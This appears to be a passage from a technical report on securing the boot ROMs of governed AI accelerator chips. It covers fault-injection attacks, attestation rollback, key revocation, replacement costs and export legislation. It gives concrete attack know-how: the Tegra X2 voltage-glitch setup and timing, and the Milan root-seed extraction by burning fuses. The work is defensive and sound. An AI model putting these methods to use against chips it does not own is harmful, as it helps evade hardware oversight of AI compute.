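These results make it realistic to demand a proof of memory safety for a boot ROM. A ROM is small, its inputs are short, and OpenTitan's processor is a RISC-V design like the one in Anthropic's model. But a boot ROM runs without Linux and controls devices directly, so someone would have to write and check models of those devices. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is now the hard part. A checked proof establishes only that a model meets a specification, and as proofs take less effort, most of the remaining work is choosing the right model and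 specification. Both work for a company that sells verification, but usbliter8 supports their argument.

Memory safety is also not enough, because a ROM that accepted every signature could still be memory safe. The specification should say that the ROM never starts code without a valid signature from an unrevoked key, and never leaves a secret readable afterward. A buyer should check that the proof covers the program in the chip, not just its design. Zhang and colleagues, for example, wrote a proof of about 7,100 lines showing that their protocol for authenticating processors during boot detects several attacks. They then wrote the C program to match the protocol and checked the match by review, so the proof does not rule out a mistake in the C code.

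### Programmable hardware and early chips

Before ordering masks, a maker can load the chip's design into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The FPGA is slower than the finished chip, but it can run the real boot ROM with the real USB controller and memory filter designs. This makes it the best place to catch a flaw like usbliter8, which came from how these three parts interacted. MacDonald and colleagues simulated hardware only one module at a time and suggest FPGAs as a more faithful alternative.

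The team would have needed equipment to send malformed packets and a monitor on the FPGA to report every write the USB controller made outside its buffer. In the A12 design, the fourth short packet would have triggered the monitor before anyone had worked out how to exploit the error.

The maker can test the real silicon once early samples arrive from the factory. Changing the ROM at this point requires new masks, but the maker has not yet sold any chips. A simple test is to boot the chip and then read every security setting. Cook and colleagues write that AWS routinely finds configuration registers that a supplier's firmware has accidentally left unlocked. A similar test during DFU might have shown Apple that the A12's memory filter was letting everything through.

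Early samples are also a good target for a hired team of attackers, who should get the source code, the circuit diagrams and a few months to work. Without the code and diagrams, they would spend most of their time reconstructing what the maker already knows.

### Outside readers, and attackers with the same tools

At least five groups or individuals found the Tegra X1 flaw once they had a copy of the ROM. If Nvidia had published the code a year before freezing it and offered a reward for bugs, one of those finders would probably have reported the flaw in time. Publishing the ROM would have helped less with usbliter8, because the error was in a circuit owned by Synopsys.

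A maker that publishes its ROM code also helps attackers, but they tend to get the code anyway. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) found the leaked source code of two Tegra X1 boot ROMs on GitHub while attacking the X1's successor, the Tegra X2. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, they say the code "massively increased" their understanding of the newer chip.

AI review helps attackers too. Mjolnir is public, and MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse its instructions for writing exploits. They think the benefit outweighs this risk, since attackers can already get exploits from general-purpose models. The researchers counted only 11 refusals by the models across 34 runs of Mjolnir and its variants.

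For updatable firmware, the argument is sound, because the maintainers can fix what they find. With a frozen ROM, the maker can fix only what it finds before the masks are made, using the models that exist by then, but attackers can scan the same code again with every later model. Moving from Flash to Argon raised the number of known bugs found from 10 to 17. A maker that freezes a ROM after a clean scan should therefore expect a better model to find something within the life of the chip. It should also keep scanning after manufacture to have a chance of finding the flaw first.

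### Making correct code go wrong

All these checks rely on the processor running the program as written, which fault injection can prevent. A sharp drop in the supply voltage, called a glitch, needs to last only a few millionths of a second. An attacker who times the glitch to occur during a signature check may get the processor to continue as if the signature were valid.

Several groups had copied the boot ROM of the Tegra X1 by glitching the chip so that it skipped the instruction that locks the ROM against reading. Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether the Tegra X2 was also susceptible. Tesla used the X2 in its driver-assistance computers, and Mercedes used it in its dashboard displays.

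The researchers worked on a development module that anyone could buy. They removed capacitors that smooth the chip's power supply and attached a transistor that could briefly short the supply to ground. An inexpensive FPGA board reset the chip and timed the transistor in steps of 20 nanoseconds.

Researchers read the unprotected part of the ROM and found a loader that Nvidia uses to examine faulty chips. The loader accepts a program over a serial cable and runs it with the highest privileges after verifying only a checksum, which anyone can calculate. Fuses disable the loader in finished products, and the ROM checks them every time the chip starts. But the loader would start if the processor took the wrong branch once during that check.

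The researchers didn't know exactly when the check happened, only that it came within 4.42 milliseconds of the reset. They calculated how long it would take to try every moment in that period:

4.42 ms ÷ 20 ns = 221,000 possible moments

221,000 attempts × 2.21 ms on average = about 8 minutes

They left the equipment running with three different glitch lengths, because most glitches fail even at the right moment. After about eight hours it had started the loader twice. They then searched only around the two successful moments, and the attack worked within ten seconds every time, usually in less than two. They do not give a success rate, and argue that the time to success matters more. A glitch that works once in a hundred attempts but can run hundreds of times a second is better for the attacker than one that works once in ten but can run only three times a second.

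With the loader running, the researchers copied the whole ROM and the keys that decrypt the next boot stage. A glitch's effect ends when the device restarts, but the owner could add a small circuit that repeats the attack at each boot. Team Xecuter built such an implant for the Nintendo Switch.

Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were susceptible. It said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. It suggested covering the circuit boards of existing products with epoxy or metal shielding, but Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could move the chip to a board designed for glitching.

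The loader would have been much less useful if it had required a signature. It is another feature added for the maker's convenience that should have been kept outside the ROM or behind the same checks as everything else.

### From a glitch to a USB flaw

On December 29, 2025, Katze presented a second way into the Tegra X2 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets, had shut down the servers that its X2-based headsets needed for activation, which left the devices almost useless. Katze objected to the waste and set out to get the headsets working again.

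In the talk's abstract, Katze describes using fault injection to copy the boot ROM from an X2 development kit, then finding a vulnerability in the code for USB recovery mode. The vulnerability was hard to exploit because it gave access to memory only as the USB controller sees it. Katze eventually gained the highest level of privilege and also demonstrated the exploit on Tesla's driver-assistance hardware.

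The flaw affects every Tegra X2, though Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the chip is no longer in production.

The Tegra X1 had been broken in much the same way. In both cases, someone glitched one chip to copy the ROM, studied the copy, and found a USB bug that owners could exploit on every other chip of that model with a cable, without soldering or a transistor. Makers therefore can't dismiss fault injection as an attack on one device at a time, and should assume that attackers will read the ROM however well the chip protects it.

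### Defending the ROM against glitches

The usual defense against a single glitch is to repeat each important check, so the attacker has to disturb the processor twice. Compilers tend to delete the repeated check as redundant, so the team has to inspect the machine code.

Programmers can also choose values that a fault is unlikely to produce. Most programs store "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, which differ in one binary digit. MacDonald and colleagues report that OpenTitan uses the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4, which differ in eight. A random fault will most likely produce some other number, and the program can treat it as an attack. Bittner and colleagues also recommend counters that confirm the program has run every step in order, and checks that each loop ended when it should. They saw most of these measures in the leaked ROM code of the revised Tegra X1, but not in the X2.

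Random delays make it harder to time a glitch. The attack on the X2 benefited from their absence, because so little happened between the reset and the fuse check that the interval hardly varied. Suppose that a glitch works only during one particular microsecond, and that the ROM waits for a random time of up to a millisecond before each check. An attacker who makes 200 attempts a second would need, on average:

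| Defence | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one check with a random delay | 1,000 | 5 seconds |
| two checks, each with its own delay | 1,000,000 | 83 minutes |
| two checks, and a one-second wait after each reset | 1,000,000 | 12 days |

The figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the attacker cannot tell when a delay ends. The chip's power consumption may reveal this, which would remove most of the benefit. Still, the one-second wait adds little overhead for a data-centre chip, which rarely restarts, though a hardware timer must enforce it.

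The chip can also detect glitches. Smartcards commonly have circuits that monitor the supply voltage, and Nvidia has patented a version in which each part of a chip monitors another part's voltage. Such a circuit may miss an unusual kind of glitch, and attackers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses instead of through the power supply. Bittner and colleagues therefore recommend using both circuits and software.

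A team can begin testing these defences before it has a chip. A simulator can run the ROM with unsigned firmware thousands of times, skip a different instruction each time, and report every case in which the firmware starts. This can find checks that nobody duplicated, but it can't show how the real circuits behave when the voltage drops, because nobody has a complete model of the possible faults. To learn that, the maker has to glitch early samples of the chip. For a governed chip, it should do so for at least as long as a determined owner would.

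## Restoring trust after a boot ROM is broken in the field

Testing will not catch every flaw, so the maker of a governed chip and the regulator relying on that chip need a plan for a break in chips already in use. On the first day, the maker should stop shipping the affected revision, and the regulator should provisionally stop accepting attestations from it. They then have to work out what an attacker could have taken, because this determines whether they can restore trust without replacing the chips.

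### Establish what was lost

The least serious loss is control of the boot on one device, as with usbliter8. Nobody has shown that usbliter8 exposes the keys in the Secure Enclave, and a governed chip with a second processor like the Secure Enclave could still sign accurate reports.

Losing the device's secret keys, which fail0verflow's exploit exposed on the Switch, is worse because the attacker can keep using them without the chip. But an attestation key identifies only one chip, so a verifier who learns of the theft can reject that chip and still trust the others.

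A secret shared by every chip of a model is far worse to lose, because an attacker needs to break only one chip. Suppose that extracting a key takes a day of laboratory work:

a different key in each of 10,000 chips: 10,000 days, or about 27 years

one key shared by all of them: 1 day

If each chip has its own key, an attacker needs access to every chip they want to imitate, though an exploit that runs over a cable in seconds makes this easier. But if all chips of a model share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one can imitate chips they have never touched. The verifier can't distinguish the stolen copy of the key from the legitimate ones, so it has to reject every chip of that model, including those of honest owners.

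The maker usually can't replace a shared secret in chips it has already sold. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reports an alleged leak of the keys in the console's boot ROM, and notes that Sony could change them only in consoles it had not yet made. Bryant (2026), in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, describes a shared secret in AMD's processors. AMD used it to check updates to microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. In four generations of processors, the secret was an example key printed in a NIST publication, and Google researchers used this to forge updates. (Bryant works for Intel, AMD's competitor, but AMD has confirmed the flaw.)

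Intel's chipsets used both a master key unique to each chip and a key shared by the whole chip family. Intel (2020) describes them in a white paper on a boot ROM flaw in its security engine, a separate processor that checks firmware and holds keys. Each chip stored its master key in fuses, encrypted with the family key. Someone who obtained the family key would still have to read the fuses of each chip they wanted to imitate.

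Positive Technologies, the security firm that found the Intel chipset flaw, reports in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* that nobody can tell afterward whether an attacker copied a key from an affected chip. The regulator should therefore assume that the attacker took every secret the exploit could reach. The maker can prepare before sale by recording, for each secret on the chip, whether other chips share it and when the hardware locks it during boot.

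The list should include other chips that the accelerator depends on. According to Intel, a graphics processor that runs confidential work relies on the protected environment of the server's main processor, which establishes trust in the graphics processor and manages the connection between the two. A broken root of trust in the main processor can therefore undermine an accelerator whose own boot ROM is sound.

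### Work out what an update can still do

An update program depends on the code that runs before it. An attacker who controls that code can block the new firmware, or report a successful installation while still running the old version. The attacker can also copy the attestation key and then install the update properly. The version number reported by such a chip is therefore not evidence that it has been repaired.

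An owner can also interfere from outside the processor. PCs use counters that can only go up, kept in flash chips, to detect a return to old data. AMD's processors order the flash chip to raise the counter but never check that it has done so. *Hello Again* (2026), a study of PC security, demonstrates that a cheap circuit on the connecting wires can block these orders, which lets the owner restore old data as often as they like. AMD could correct this in firmware. A governed chip that keeps its version counter in a separate part should read the counter back over an authenticated connection after every change.

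Even a genuine update may not stop the owner from going back to the old firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates this on Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. Milan has a secure processor that starts the chip and signs attestations, so cloud customers can check a server without trusting the cloud provider. The provider is in much the same position as the owner of a governed chip.

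Milan's boot ROM checks the signature on the next stage while that stage is still encrypted. It then decrypts the stage with a key loaded from flash, which is protected only by a secret shared by every Milan chip. Anyone who extracts the secret from one chip can substitute a different decryption key on any other. The signature remains valid, but the stage decrypts to a different program, and Shen and Qin used this to run their own code.

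In response, AMD stopped encrypting this firmware in 2021 and raised its version number. AMD says in its security notice *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that the attack does not work on firmware released since then. This is true, but the boot ROM still accepts the earlier firmware, and the server's owner can reinstall it.

### Check whether attestation can still identify repaired chips

AMD's update did allow customers to tell repaired Milan chips from unrepaired ones, because the attestation key depends on the firmware version. The chip has a secret root seed in its fuses and calculates a series of seeds from it. Simplified:

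seed for version 255 = root seed

seed for version n = H(seed for version n + 1)

The boot ROM gives each firmware release only the seed for its own version, and the chip derives the attestation key from that seed. Each seed is a hash of the next version's seed, and the hash cannot be reversed, so version 3 firmware can calculate the seeds for versions 2, 1 and 0 but not for version 4. AMD issues a separate certificate for each version. An attacker who rolls back to old firmware can therefore sign reports only with an old key, which a customer can reject.

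AMD tells customers which firmware versions to require. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers a later flaw, gives a minimum version of 29 for one part of Milan's firmware. Such a minimum is useful only while the root seed stays secret.

Shen and Qin then extracted the root seed. The boot ROM blocks later code from reading the seed's fuses, but not from burning more of them. Burning an intact fuse changes the seed and therefore the attestation key, while burning one that is already burnt changes nothing. They could therefore recover all 256 bits by watching for changes in the key. In a second method they found, the attacker burns their own public key into an unused set of fuses and signs firmware with version number 255.

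An attacker who has the root seed can sign a convincing report for any firmware version, even one that AMD has not released. Shen and Qin reported this to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. But that flaw is in mask ROM, so attackers can exploit it for as long as people use the chips.

Attestation can identify repaired chips only if the signing key changes with the firmware and the attacker cannot reach the secret it is derived from. Both conditions held in the first attack on Milan because the researchers gained control after the boot ROM had calculated the seed for the old version and locked the root seed. Attestation could not identify repaired chips after an exploit like the one on the Tegra X1, which takes over the boot ROM before it locks the secrets.

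A processor separate from the flawed one can also provide a trustworthy report. After the forged microcode updates, AMD released a fix, and customers can use attestation to confirm that it is installed. The secure processor signs the attestation report, while the flaw was in the main processor's microcode loader.

### Renew the attestation keys if the boot ROM is sound

If a flaw in later firmware exposes attestation keys, the maker may be able to issue new ones to chips in the field. Intel did this after flaws in its security engine's firmware in 2017. As Intel describes the process:

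1. Intel releases repaired firmware with a higher version number and generates new attestation keys.
2. When a chip starts the repaired firmware, its boot ROM calculates a provisioning key from the chip's master key and that version number.
3. Intel's server uses the provisioning key to ensure that only repaired firmware receives a new attestation key.
4. Intel revokes the old attestation key, or the whole group of keys it belongs to.

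This process relies on the boot ROM to keep the master key secret, which the flaw described in Intel's white paper made impossible. For several hundred microseconds after each reset, the filter that controls which parts of the chip may write to the security engine's memory was off, and another part of the chip could take over the boot ROM. An attacker who obtained the master key could calculate the provisioning key for the repaired version and presumably collect the new attestation key too. Intel acknowledges that once the boot ROM is compromised, recovery "cannot be done securely anymore".

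Intel fixed the flaw in later chips by having the hardware turn on the filter before the boot ROM starts. For earlier chips, Positive Technologies suggested that users move to newer processors or stop using the security engine to encrypt disks.

### Block the entry point

A chip maker can sometimes block access to a flaw it cannot repair. Intel's updates stop other parts of the chip from sending data to the security engine while the engine's filter is off. On two chip families, an update also turns off a debugging connection over USB. Intel claims only that these measures block known attacks.

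They also fail if the owner can reinstall the old firmware. Of the eight chip families in Intel's table, four have hardware that can block outdated versions, and on three of those the computer's manufacturer had to enable it. On the other four, someone with physical access can undo the update.

A device may have several ways to enter recovery mode. On the Switch, a user can press a combination of buttons, software can request the mode, and the console enters it automatically if its internal storage is missing. Disabling the buttons would block only the first of these, whereas a fuse that turns off recovery mode inside the chip would block all three.

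Blocking access to the flaw works best for owners who want protection from someone else. For its Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which have Milan's flaw but no versioned attestation keys, AMD advises preventing unauthorised changes to the flash chip. This could protect a company from a thief or a dishonest supplier, but it does nothing to stop an owner who wants to change the chip.

### Revoke the certificates

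A certificate is the maker's signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. The maker revokes it by publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept it. NVIDIA already runs an online service that reports whether a device's certificate is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", according to its *API Documentation*. The sample response in the documentation is valid for one day, so a verifier that reuses a saved response could accept a revoked chip for up to a day.

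The maker can also suspend a certificate while it investigates. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a warning for certificates revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which in ordinary certificate systems marks a revocation that the issuer can reverse. A suspension would suit the first days after a boot ROM is broken, though a regulator should treat the warning as a failed check.

Revoking a key has no effect on verifiers that do not check an up-to-date revocation list. In 2025 researchers built a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel added the key to its revocation lists and told verifiers to download a version published after the afternoon of November 9. A sample checking tool that came with the bot contained an older list, so it continued to accept the false attestations.

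Verifiers may also delay declaring unrepaired machines out of date, because doing so all at once could cut off a large share of users. Intel describes grace periods that give users time to update. If a customer does not ask for the newest verification data, Intel's service may return the data from before the latest repair for up to 12 months, though an Intel page on grace periods gives a delay of about six to eight weeks. The regulator of a governed chip should ask for the newest data on the day it appears, because the owner could use a grace period to exploit a published flaw.

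A failed attestation check does not prove that the owner has cheated. Nvidia's Hopper accelerators can permanently turn off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements in their attestations. Nvidia warns that older drivers then report a failure although nothing is wrong with the chip's security. Owners need a way to explain such failures to the regulator before it penalises them.

Revocation can keep a chip out of any arrangement that requires a valid attestation, such as a contract with a cloud customer or an export licence, but the chip can still compute. If the owner controls the boot ROM, even a rule that the chip must stop without a current certificate may fail, because the owner can remove the code that enforces it.

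### Inspect the chips

An inspector can confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are and look for added circuits, such as the implants made for the Switch. They can also remove power from a server, read its flash with separate equipment and compare the contents with the maker's release. The server can't be trusted to read its own flash, because the attacker's code could return a clean copy. Rewriting the flash from a trusted image removes any malicious firmware stored there, and AMD recommends doing so, according to Shen and Qin.

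An exploit that runs only in working memory is gone once the inspector restarts the chip, and the owner can repeat it after the inspector leaves. With a few exceptions, an inspector also cannot tell whether someone copied a key. One exception is the attack on Milan that recovers the root seed one bit at a time, because it burns the seed's intact fuses in the process. The chip's own reports should then no longer match AMD's certificates for it, although the attacker's copy of the original seed still matches them.

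Many security guarantees exclude physical attacks. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that one such attack falls outside its threat model. It fixed the flaw anyway, but it had not promised to. The buyer of a governed chip should get a contract that requires the maker to respond when an owner attacks the chip with laboratory equipment.

### Stop sales, then replace the chips or wait

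The maker should hold all stock of the affected revision, including chips at distributors. If the chips can still be patched at the factory, the maker may be able to save this stock, as Nintendo did with new consoles in 2018. Otherwise it has to scrap the chips or sell them to customers who do not need the governed functions.

Once an attacker can reach the secrets in the boot ROM, replacement is the only complete remedy for chips already in use. The operator may be able to keep the expensive chip if the root of trust is on a replaceable module and the chip will accept a new one. *Hello Again* describes an Intel processor that had been paired with a flash chip and would accept no other key, so a broken flash chip could not be replaced. A governed chip needs to be able to pair with a new module, but only with the regulator's approval.

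Waiting for the chips to wear out costs least, and it may be acceptable if the attacker gained only temporary control and the owner has little reason to exploit the flaw. The regulator should record when each chip leaves service and make sure it is destroyed, because an old accelerator is still useful to a buyer who wants to avoid the rules.

It was never realistic to replace the 18 to 20 million vulnerable Switches or the hundreds of millions of devices that checkm8 affected. Their makers did not know where most of them were, and many owners would not have sent them in. Large accelerators are easier to recall because there are fewer of them and most are in data centres with known addresses. Operators also tend to replace them sooner than families replace consoles. But each one costs far more, and an operator cannot easily do without thousands of them while it waits for new ones.

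### A worked example of replacement

Consider an operator with 10,000 accelerators, all two years old when someone publishes an exploit that exposes their keys. Every value in this table is an assumption:

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Price of a replacement accelerator | $40,000 |
| Service life | 5 years |
| Correcting and retesting the boot ROM | 2 months |
| Making new masks and manufacturing the chips | 4 months |
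| Packaging, testing and approval | 3 months |
| Replacing all 10,000, at a steady rate | 3 months |
| Labour and lost computing time | $1,000 per accelerator |
| Engineering and masks for the new revision | $10 million |

The first new accelerator would arrive nine months after the break, and the last after twelve. As a rough comparison, NXP guaranteed corrected versions of its LPC55S6x microcontrollers about five or six months after Abbott found the second flaw in their ROM. An accelerator is much more complicated, so nine months may be optimistic, especially if other customers have already reserved the factory's capacity.

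The new accelerators would cost 10,000 × $40,000 = $400 million. But the operator would have had to buy replacements three years later anyway, so the loss is the unused life of the old ones. An accelerator costs $40,000 ÷ 5 = $8,000 per year of service. The average replacement happens 10.5 months after the break, or 0.875 years, which leaves 2.125 years unused:

unused life: 10,000 × 2.125 years × $8,000 = $170 million

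labour and lost computing time: 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million

new revision: $10 million

total: $190 million

The maker could spread the cost of the revision over all its customers. Accelerators also probably lose value faster in their early years than this calculation assumes, which would make the loss smaller. If the root of trust were on a replaceable module with an assumed price of $500, new modules for all 10,000 would cost $5 million.

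Replacement also leaves a long gap in control:

waiting for retirement: 10,000 × 3 years = 30,000 accelerator-years

replacement: 10,000 × 0.875 years = 8,750 accelerator-years

Replacing the accelerators removes about 71% of the exposure, but none of it in the first nine months. Until then, the regulator would need evidence from outside the chips, such as on-site inspectors or independent power meters. If the maker already sells a newer model with a sound boot ROM, the operator could switch to it and avoid most of the wait. Before buying, the operator should confirm that the newer model does not have the same flaw, and agree with the maker on who will pay if it does.

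## Choosing the balance for a governed AI chip

Replacing 10,000 accelerators after someone breaks their boot ROM could cost about $190 million, so a designer would much rather be able to repair the ROM. But anyone who can repair the first code a chip runs can also change it for other purposes, and the owner of a governed chip has reason to fear that. The right balance depends mostly on who the owner is and whether anyone can make them install a repair.

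### When the attacker owns the chip

The owner of a governed chip may want its boot ROM's security to fail. They can keep the chip in a laboratory for years, buy spares to destroy, and hire people who have broken the security of other chips. If somebody else publishes a flaw, the owner can exploit it and decline the repair.

They may also have a lot of money at stake. A $10 million project to break the boot ROM would add only 2.5% to the assumed $400 million price of 10,000 accelerators, and an exploit that works on one chip should work on all of them.

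*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It points out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas on a governed chip "the users themselves could be attackers". It borrows a scale for how hard such users will try. A minimally adversarial user spends little and very much wants to avoid being caught. A covertly adversarial user spends heavily but still wants to avoid being caught. An openly adversarial user spends heavily and does not care about being caught.

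Today's chips suit the low end of that scale. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AI chips already have many of the necessary features, but makers do not usually design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gap.

### What the main proposals say about repair

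CNAS strongly favours repair. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was current and it had a valid operating licence where the rules required one. If researchers found a flaw in the firmware, users "would have no choice but to update". A later CNAS working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), lists forced security updates as one purpose of such licences.

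A more ambitious design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate guarantee processor. This processor would watch the data going in and out, check it against agreed rules and stop the chip if necessary. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Each update would need signatures from a minimum number of authorised parties.

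*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two uses of a governed AI chip. If the chip only reports on its own use, updates can be voluntary, because the attestation shows which version of the rules it follows. If the chip has to enforce the rules, voluntary updates are not enough, because operators "could simply not install the updated guarantees".

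All these designs depend on secure boot. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have it, along with protection against rollback and voltage glitches, and they warn that secure boot does not fully resist physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question how well existing secure boot technology would protect these mechanisms from tampering. This question is central for a boot ROM because the module that forces users to update also starts by running its own first piece of code. If that code has a usable flaw, users can again refuse updates.

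The proposals also rely on enclosures to keep owners away from the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves marks for an inspector to find, while a tamper-responsive one wipes the chip's keys or disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest US government rating for physical security. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although somebody broke an older IBM model. It is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An accelerator is harder to seal than these devices because it gives off far more heat.

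A good enclosure would make fault injection much harder. But any enclosure needs openings for data, so it would do little against flaws like those in the Tegra X1 and the iPhones, which attackers reached through a port the designers had provided.

### What US law may soon require

The Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms for AI chips exported from the United States, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three of those bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill.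 Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version's definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and includes periodic on-site audits. If the Commerce Department chose audits, an exporter could comply without changing the boot ROM.

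The toughest option would make each chip respond to signals that reveal its location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that "yeah, of course we can do this", but Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

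Tracking a chip may be feasible without being secure. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the chip would sign its answers with a private key, which an owner could copy and load onto another machine in a permitted country. That machine would then answer in place of the smuggled chip. A boot ROM flaw that exposes the key would make this possible.

Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a first mechanism, two years to assess stronger ones, and up to two more to require them. Rehman finds this far too slow. But most chips that will ship in late 2027 probably already have final or nearly final boot ROMs, so the first requirement has to work with existing roots of trust. Only the later requirement could apply to chips whose designers planned from the start for a hostile owner.

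Two other provisions would matter if a boot ROM were broken. Companies would have to report evidence of tampering, and the Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman objects that the record is optional. A regulator would need such a record if it had to recall one chip revision or stop trusting it.

### The case for a root that nobody can change

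If a foreign buyer chooses a chip that its maker can repair, the maker's government may also be able to switch it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that no chip should have a backdoor or a kill switch because either would help hackers. Beijing has also denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

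Nvidia has since accepted some tracking. According to Faisal, it said on November 30, 2026, that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Tracking alone does not stop a chip, so Nvidia can require it and still oppose kill switches. An update that the owner must install to keep the chip running would be harder to reconcile with that opposition.

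CNAS, which supports governed chips, answers the charge of spying by saying that good designs need no secret monitoring. It cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to private data, as the example to avoid. The flexHEG design would be public, and the chip would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge.

The fear of a shutdown is harder to answer. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that if a chip needs a current licence for any use, the licence is "effectively a remote off-switch". They add that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner can block a command to stop but cannot forge permission to continue.

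A mask ROM with no patch route prevents a coerced change to the first code the chip runs, but not to the signed firmware that this code starts. The owner is safe from a coerced update only if the chip also keeps working without it.

A fixed root also gives rival states something to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The same could be done with a boot ROM. If 1% of a large shipment had an altered ROM, the chance that a random sample of 300 chips would contain none of them is:

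0.99³⁰⁰ = about 5%

The result of a ROM inspection stays valid for the life of the chips, provided that the inspectors also check any fuses that can patch the ROM. A scan of rewritable memory shows only what it held that day. Inspection also carries a risk, since a state that studies the ROM closely may find a flaw and tell nobody.

### The case for a root that the maker can repair

One usable flaw in a frozen ROM can end enforcement on every chip that contains it, for as long as those chips run. The histories of four designs give a rough idea of how often this happens. Counting from the first products to the first public USB exploit, the Tegra X1 lasted about three years, the Tegra X2 nine, Apple's A5 to A11 family eight, and the A12 and A13 almost eight:

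4 breaks ÷ 28 years = about 14% a year

This overstates the risk for boot ROMs in general, because it leaves out designs that nobody has broken. It may also understate the risk, because it counts only public exploits and AI tools for finding flaws keep improving. For a carefully built ROM, 5% a year seems a moderate guess. Over five years, that gives a 23% chance of at least one usable flaw.

If the maker can repair the ROM and the owners install the repair, such a flaw opens a gap of only a few months.

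### A simple model of the choice

A designer can compare the two options by their exposure, meaning the number of years in which a chip's owner could evade its rules. The model needs five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| h | yearly chance of a usable flaw in the ROM | 5% |
| k | yearly chance that someone compromises the update authority | 1% |
| L | service life of the chip | 5 years |
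| d | time from the flaw's discovery to its repair | 3 months |
| u | share of chips that never receive the repair | 10% or 90% |

The update authority is whoever can approve a change to the root of trust. A stolen signing key, a corrupt insider or a government order could compromise that authority.

For small rates, the chance of a flaw during the chip's life is about hL. On average the flaw appears halfway through, which leaves L/2 years of exposure if nobody can repair it:

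frozen root: hL × L/2

A repairable root has three sources of exposure:

chips that never get the repair: u × hL × L/2

chips that wait for the repair: (1 − u) × hL × d

compromise of the update authority: kL × L/2

The last line assumes the worst case, in which a compromise affects every chip and nobody can undo it. Adding the three lines and comparing the total with the frozen root shows that repairability reduces exposure when:

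k < h(1 − u)(1 − 2d/L)

With the values above, the limit on k is:

if 10% of chips never get the repair: 5% × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 4% a year

if 90% never get it: 5% × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45% a year

For 10,000 chips and k = 1%, the exposure in chip-years is:

| Root | Never repaired | Waiting for repair | Authority compromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | 6,250 | 0 | 0 | 6,250 |
| repairable, u = 10% | 625 | 563 | 1,250 | 2,438 |
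| repairable, u = 90% | 5,625 | 63 | 1,250 | 6,938 |

The repairable root reduces exposure by about 60% if most owners install the repair, and increases it by 11% if most do not. The inputs are guesses, but u matters regardless of their exact values.

The limit on k is optimistic in some respects. A patch route has its own unrepairable code or circuits, and the extra yearly risk from flaws in them uses up part of the limit. Patches also cannot fix every flaw. If they could fix only half, the limit would halve.

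The model also treats every year of exposure as equally bad. A state that fears a coerced shutdown might consider a compromised update authority ten times as harmful as a flaw that lets owners evade the rules. For that state, the limit falls from 4% to 0.4%, even if nearly every owner installs repairs. Two states can therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether the chip should be repairable.

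### Which chips stay unpatched

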